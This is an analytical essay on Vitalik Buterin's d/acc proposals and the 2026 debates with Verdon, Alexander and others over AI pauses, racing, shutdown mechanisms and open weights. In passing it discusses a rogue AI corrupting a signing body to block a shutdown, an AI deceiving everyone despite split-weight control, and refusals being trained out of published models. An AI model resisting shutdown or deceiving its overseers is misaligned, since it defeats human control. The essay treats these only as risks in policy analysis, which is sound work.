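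In the squared case, the lead measured in time stays the same, with the follower reaching every level about 0.09 time units after the leader. But the amount the leader can do in that interval grows. A six-month lead would hardly matter if AI changed little in that time, or if even a superintelligence needed years to build its factories. It could be decisive if AI advanced several generations in those six months and the leader could attack with what already existed. The formula can't hold for long, since the leader's level becomes infinite just after *t* = 0.9, and real AIs would run short of chips and electricity well before that. Still, Buterin told Wiblin that something worse than smooth growth was possible, in which one AI makes a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic discovery, and uses it to find all the other leaps before anyone else.

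These 2024 remarks are a problem for Buterin's 2025 essay, which relies on the second-strongest AI staying close to the strongest. He partly acknowledges this, writing that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He concludes that AI technology should spread and that superintelligence should come later. His defences therefore work only if something else has already limited the leader's advantage.

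### The soft pause

Buterin had proposed an emergency brake, a "soft pause", six months before he answered *AI 2027*. In *Vitalik's new article*, a translated edition of the January essay on d/acc, Buterin (2025) called the safety community's argument about time the most compelling objection he had received. The argument was that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so people must slow down harmful technology as well as speed up the helpful kind. He admitted that in 2023 he had offered little on this beyond a vague appeal not to build dangerous forms of superintelligence. His first remedy was legal liability, and he would turn to the soft pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

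Buterin's proposed pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. It would begin if a nearly superintelligent AI showed signs of starting to do things that could lead to catastrophe. He thinks even so short a delay would be worthwhile because, as Windows Central quotes him, a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth "a hundred years of work" in ordinary conditions.

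Governments could begin by making owners register AI hardware and verify its location. In a more advanced version, manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would not name particular machines, so the bodies could not switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running. Buterin likes this all-or-nothing design because governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules.

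Since all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop industrial AI everywhere by refusing. A rogue AI would therefore find it hard to prevent a shutdown by corrupting only one of them. The arrangement also gives each body great bargaining power. Buterin designed d/acc to avoid giving people that kind of power, and he accepts it here only as a power to halt everyone equally.

It is unclear whether anyone could introduce the system. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported one user's reply that the pause was naive without military enforcement, which "clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult in some way. The secure chips would make enforcement easier once in place, but somebody would still have to persuade or compel manufacturers and rival governments to adopt them, and data centres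 already running on older chips would need separate treatment.

The trigger for the pause is also a weak point. In Kokotajlo's story, OpenBrain's leaders and the American government trust the AI until it is too late, so nobody would see a reason to withhold a signature. A pause would also take computing power from friendly AIs as well as hostile ones, so it would help most if people spent the time on work that needs little computing power, such as installing air filters. Buterin calls the measure a stopgap. By proposing it, he conceded that defensive technology might not be ready in time and that someone might then have to restrain AI directly.

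### Computer security in 2026

Advances in AI have already begun to test Buterin's optimism about defence against hacking. In May 2026, according to the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless, he argued that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important tools in computer security. He granted that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can greatly speed up attacks, but expected developers to use AI to find the flaws first. Haberler's *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt* (2026) reported that in September he rejected the view that AI-assisted attacks will inevitably destroy the security of cryptocurrencies, arguing that the same technology can make software safer.

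Formal verification used to be too slow and expensive for most software because experts had to write the proofs largely by hand. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* gives some reason to think this is changing. Within a year, AI systems had helped solve several problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, and had translated proofs that won Fields Medals into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the proofs are real, and proving things about programs takes much the same skill. Buterin raised the remaining difficulty in his reply to *AI 2027*. People have to specify what a program should do, and a program can perfectly satisfy a specification that leaves something out.

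Proofs about programs also rest on assumptions about mathematics. Encryption is secure only if certain problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. If AI finds a shortcut, the encryption can be broken even when the code that implements it has no errors. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reported that Buterin warned in October that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital assets, private messages and blockchains.

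Less than two months later, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that the government and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, said there were worse things than cracking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

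Neither Galois nor Mowshowitz compares the attacks that AI has made possible with those it has prevented, so their reports don't show which side has gained more. They do suggest that defenders are slower to benefit, as they are with flaws in old software. Defenders have to replace encryption across millions of systems, and new encryption doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Defenders in 2026 at least had some warning. Mowshowitz thinks the consequences of such discoveries would be more frightening if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead over everyone else. That is awkward for Buterin, who wants AI capabilities to spread so that no one gets too far ahead, because defenders have less time to replace what a new model can break when capabilities spread faster.

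## Should AI development go faster, and should careful companies lead it?

Buterin wants superintelligence to arrive later and AI technology to spread widely. Accelerationists object to the delay. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, would welcome a delay but doubts the world will agree to one. If it doesn't, he wants the most careful companies to stay well ahead of everyone else. That is hard to combine with spreading the technology widely, as Buterin wants.

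### Verdon and the cost of waiting

Buterin and Guillaume Verdon argued about the speed of AI development in the 2026 debate on the a16z crypto podcast. Verdon runs Extropic, which designs hardware for AI, so he has a commercial interest in rapid progress as well as a philosophical one. Much of their disagreement is about whether anyone can choose how fast AI arrives and what form it takes.

Verdon's theory leaves little room for such a choice. If competition favours whichever civilisation captures the most energy, a country that holds back will lose ground to one that doesn't. Buterin thinks people can steer technology, as they did with solar panels. In a 2026 post quoted by erdscribe, he favoured "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". He was less confident that people can control the speed. According to Coinlive, he said in the debate that artificial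 general intelligence (AGI) would be safer in eight years than in four, but questioned whether humanity can choose the later date.

Accepting that doubt means conceding a good deal to Verdon about competition, but it doesn't make faster progress desirable, because a civilisation can outcompete others without giving its people good lives. Verdon's argument that variety speeds up adaptation also depends on the failures dying out while the rest of the population carries on, which couldn't happen if one failed experiment killed everyone.

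Accelerationists also argue that people will die because of delays, as Andreessen did in his manifesto. Buterin said that delaying AGI by four years would be worthwhile but delaying it by 400 would be unacceptable.

A rough calculation shows how both judgements can be right. Suppose AGI would prevent a quarter of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, or 15 million. A four-year delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. At the same rate, a 400-year delay would mean 6 billion more deaths and would have to cut that chance by more than 75 points. Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8 or 9 percent in 2024, so by that estimate no delay could reduce it by 75 points. The calculation leaves out people not yet born. Counting them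 would make extinction much worse and a long delay easier to defend.

It also assumes that waiting makes AI safer, which depends on how people use the time. Buterin expects some benefit because more computing power can't speed up the work of involving people and respecting their circumstances. He pointed to American cities where some residents build advanced technology while others are homeless. The example shows that technical progress can leave people behind, but not that slower progress would reduce homelessness. Buterin has a better argument for delay, which is that people could use the time to deploy filters, vaccines and secure software.

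Verdon and Buterin are closer on the power that restrictions create. Verdon dislikes regulators who suppress variety, and Buterin designed d/acc partly to avoid giving anyone that kind of control. Coinlive reported that Buterin named two dangers in the debate, that AI falls into the wrong hands and that it makes authoritarian rule permanent. He said the second keeps him awake at night. Verdon's case for variety is also a case against letting one company or government own the best AI. This gives them common ground on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. They disagree about whether going faster protects that variety or lets one developer get far ahead of the rest.

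Some accelerationists suspect that AI companies talk about danger to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can still write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Buterin's preference for liability, and for a soft pause that stops everyone at once, partly addresses that concern.

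### Alexander's fallback

Alexander, who is not an accelerationist, wrote *Against SURA* in the autumn of 2026 to oppose a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies that take AI alignment seriously must stop even if they expect their rivals to continue. It also says that their employees should resign, including safety staff and those who think their employer is better than its competitors, and that concerned countries should restrict AI even if others, such as China, race on.

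Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity does well will come from the fallback, Plan C. In Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Plan C has four steps:

1. Companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves. There may be only one of them by then.
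3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

A global pause needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology to detect cheating, while Plan C needs people who care about safety to be working inside the leading companies. Alexander argues that if those people resign to improve the odds of a global pause, which he considers unlikely, they damage Plan C, the fallback. He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

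Much depends on how well Plan C would work. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, and humanity survives 90 percent of the time if it does. Suppose too that mass resignations would raise the chance of a pause to 15 percent but make Plan C a fifth less likely to succeed. If Plan C would otherwise succeed half the time, the resignations reduce humanity's overall chance of survival from 54 percent to about 48 percent. If it would otherwise succeed only 10 percent of the time, they increase it from 18 percent to about 20 percent. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in the middle of a race can therefore favour SURA without being careless about consequences.

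Mowshowitz agrees that a fallback matters and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that resignations would do Plan C much harm, and expects reasonable versions of SURA to help it on balance. He thinks people who leave and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. He also sees less practical difference between the camps than the argument implies, since both support campaigning for a global pause.

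In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposed a middle option in which one leading company would stop its largest training runs and move the staff to alignment and product work. The company would resume training if others didn't follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. Alexander's objection to handing careless companies the lead applies far less to a pause that can end. The company would still need to decide how long to wait and what counts as others following, under pressure from investors and with a shrinking lead.

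### A race by another name

Buterin published his reply on 28 November 2026 and said he had only medium confidence in it. He had counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager, and much of his argument draws on Alexander's earlier writing. In the 2010s, Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for people who are wrong.

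Buterin thinks Plan C abandons that ideal. He compares it to a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate, and finds Alexander's version wiser in tone but the same in function. In both, the argument is that AI is dangerous and "we" are the good people, so we should build it before the bad people do. Any company or country can reason this way about itself, and building an AI first isn't evidence that it is the best at deciding what to do with it.

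Buterin also makes a moral argument. Children learn that evil means pursuing selfish goals at other people's expense, and he thinks adults also need to notice that their opponents often have equally good reason to believe in their own cause. Someone who tramples on the other side for the sake of justice can then do as much harm as someone who does it out of greed. He therefore asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule, and he thinks the result would be bad if every side that calls itself good raced for superintelligence. He blames a change in the Bay Area's AI circles, which he says used to think in terms of large coalitions and now think in terms of small ones.

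To a government in Beijing or Delhi, Plan C would look like a race for national dominance for years, because the promised pause comes only at the end and outsiders can't verify intentions. Outsiders could eventually see a difference if a mutual pause were on offer, because a company following Alexander's advice would accept it, while a nationalist would refuse it and keep the lead. Buterin's comparison is fair to companies that merely say they would prefer a pause, but less fair to one that uses its money and political influence to try to get one.

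Plan C also leaves less time to prepare defenses. Suppose the careful companies would reach dangerous AI in 36 months and the careless ones in 42. If the careful companies race, they get there in 24 months, and the careless ones, by copying some of their methods, get there in 36. The careful companies' lead grows from six months to twelve, but the first dangerous AI arrives a year sooner, and everyone else has six fewer months to install filters and repair software before the careless companies catch up. This is a loss by d/acc's standards, though it is worth accepting if twelve months is enough to solve alignment and six is not.

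### Would the careful companies trust one another?

Buterin also doubts that the plan would work. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he said it rests on the assumptions that somebody can align a powerful AI and separate its capabilities from what makes it safe, and that the leader can keep control of it during a high-pressure race.

If several companies follow Plan C, each may come to see the others as the threat. A company that develops AI faster, or with weaker safeguards, would seem to its rivals to endanger everyone, even if it also claims to be protecting the public. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported Buterin's warning that this could end in confrontation and an arms race. Companies protecting a lead would also have an incentive to keep secrets and to keep narrowing the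 group they trust.

Secrecy is a particular problem for the pause in the middle of the plan. A company that stops while a partner secretly continues loses its lead and its say over what happens next, so each needs to be able to check on the others. Companies that have spent years hiding their methods will have few ways to do that. They must also agree on when the outsiders are about to catch up. If any member can end the pause, the one with the most alarming estimate of the outsiders' progress decides for all of them. Two or three companies might manage such a pause if they arranged inspections early. Starting inspections would be much harder once dangerous AI was close.

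Even if Plan C succeeded, most of humanity would have to rely on the goodwill of a few firms for a share of AI's wealth, at a time when those firms needed other people least. Buterin noted that the leading companies' ideas for sharing that wealth focus on citizens of their own country. People elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to any of it.

### Surrender, or refusing to join?

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. He insisted that he prefers bargains that benefit both sides and had repeatedly said so. But he argued that if someone tries hard for a bargain and fails, it doesn't follow that others should press the better side to surrender.

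In his analogies, giving up would benefit someone worse. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He wants countries to avoid war, but wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but thinks none should do so while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

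Pace answered with cases in which the better side is also creating the danger. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it has already stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest them too. In another, a country races to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, so that it can seize power before a worse country does. In the last, which is barely an analogy, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than the competition, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

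Pace points out that a careful AI company could cause the catastrophe itself, and that its discoveries can help its rivals. Most of Alexander's examples lack these risks. Voting for the Democrats doesn't risk killing everyone, and Ukraine's army doesn't bring Russia closer to victory by fighting. Nuclear weapons are the best of Alexander's comparisons, because a good country's arsenal is dangerous too. But a country can keep warheads for decades without using them, whereas Plan C ends with releasing the AI.

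In Pace's militia example, the government has already defeated the cartels and can arrest whoever remains, whereas Alexander is worried about a world in which no government has stopped anyone. Pace's examples are good guidance for governments and voters, who should not excuse a company from the rules because it means well. They are less help to an employee who expects a worse company to take the lead as soon as she resigns. She has to judge whether her work does more to make the eventual AI safe than to hasten it, and the answer may differ between someone who studies alignment and someone who makes the model more capable. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, both should leave. EconoTimes reported that Buterin presents SURA as one option among several, alongside working entirely on something socially beneficial and leaving the field quietly and with dignity.

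### The transparent sandbox

Buterin ends his essay by asking how he would approach safety if he worried more about superintelligence and were more hostile to open weights, but kept the morality he had learnt from Alexander. For someone with those views, he proposes a "transparent sandbox". It would physically split a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the complete set.

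One way to do this is to split the model between countries. Such models pass each input through many layers of calculation, so one country could hold the early layers and another the later ones, and they would send the intermediate results back and forth. Neither country could run the model alone, so either could stop it. This resembles the signatures in Buterin's soft pause, but it applies to one model instead of the world's computing power.

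The split would slow the model down because the model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece would need a round trip between the sites. If each trip took a tenth of a second, a single answer could grow by at most ten pieces, or several words, per second. This is tolerable for research, and the system could handle many questions in parallel. Training would be harder to split because it requires moving far more data.

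The sandbox would help most against theft and against a company or government that wanted sole use of a superintelligence. It would help less against an AI that deceived everyone, since two countries can trust the same misleading answer. It also wouldn't bind a developer who stayed outside it and kept a whole model. As with a global pause, countries would first have to agree to it, though perhaps a few could start before the rest joined.

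### Whom do open weights protect?

When a laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone can have the complete set. Buterin sympathises with the laboratories that do this, including Chinese ones. American critics call some of these laboratories "distillation attackers" for training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, an insult he finds hard to take seriously. He compares AI to the industrial revolution, when people outside Europe had to face industrialised opponents without industry of their own. If AI is that important, he thinks a small group in one country shouldn't decide who gets first-class access to it.

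The issue had become political by July 2026, when the American government considered restricting open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, described an open letter that the chip maker Nvidia organised against restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed it days late. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban, and Masnick accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and closed laboratories compete with those models. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked whether anyone could implement a ban. Nobody can recall files that people have already copied, so a ban would bind law-abiding companies much more than criminals.

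That same permanence is the best argument against publishing a dangerous model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor its use. Whether publication counts as defence in Buterin's sense depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have the model, which varies between fields.

Open weights clearly help protect against persuasion and dependence. The loyal AI analyst that Buterin wants on every device has to run there without a distant company's permission, and a country with its own copy of a model can't lose access in a trade dispute. Open weights offer people less protection against their own government, because the police can download the same model and have more computers to run it on.

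In computer security, publishing a bug-finding tool gives it to everyone on the same day, so the owners of old, unmaintained software get no head start over attackers. The problem looks worse in biology. A model that helps design both vaccines and pathogens gives defenders only a vaccine design, which must then be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people, while an attacker might need to release a pathogen successfully only once.

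Open weights therefore serve decentralisation much more reliably than defence, and when the two conflict, Buterin leans towards decentralisation because he fears permanent tyranny. Delaying publication would ease the conflict, since hospitals, software maintainers and vaccine researchers could use a new model for some months before its weights became public. But a company holding the model in the meantime would have the temporary lead that Buterin distrusts, unless several countries held it jointly in something like his sandbox.
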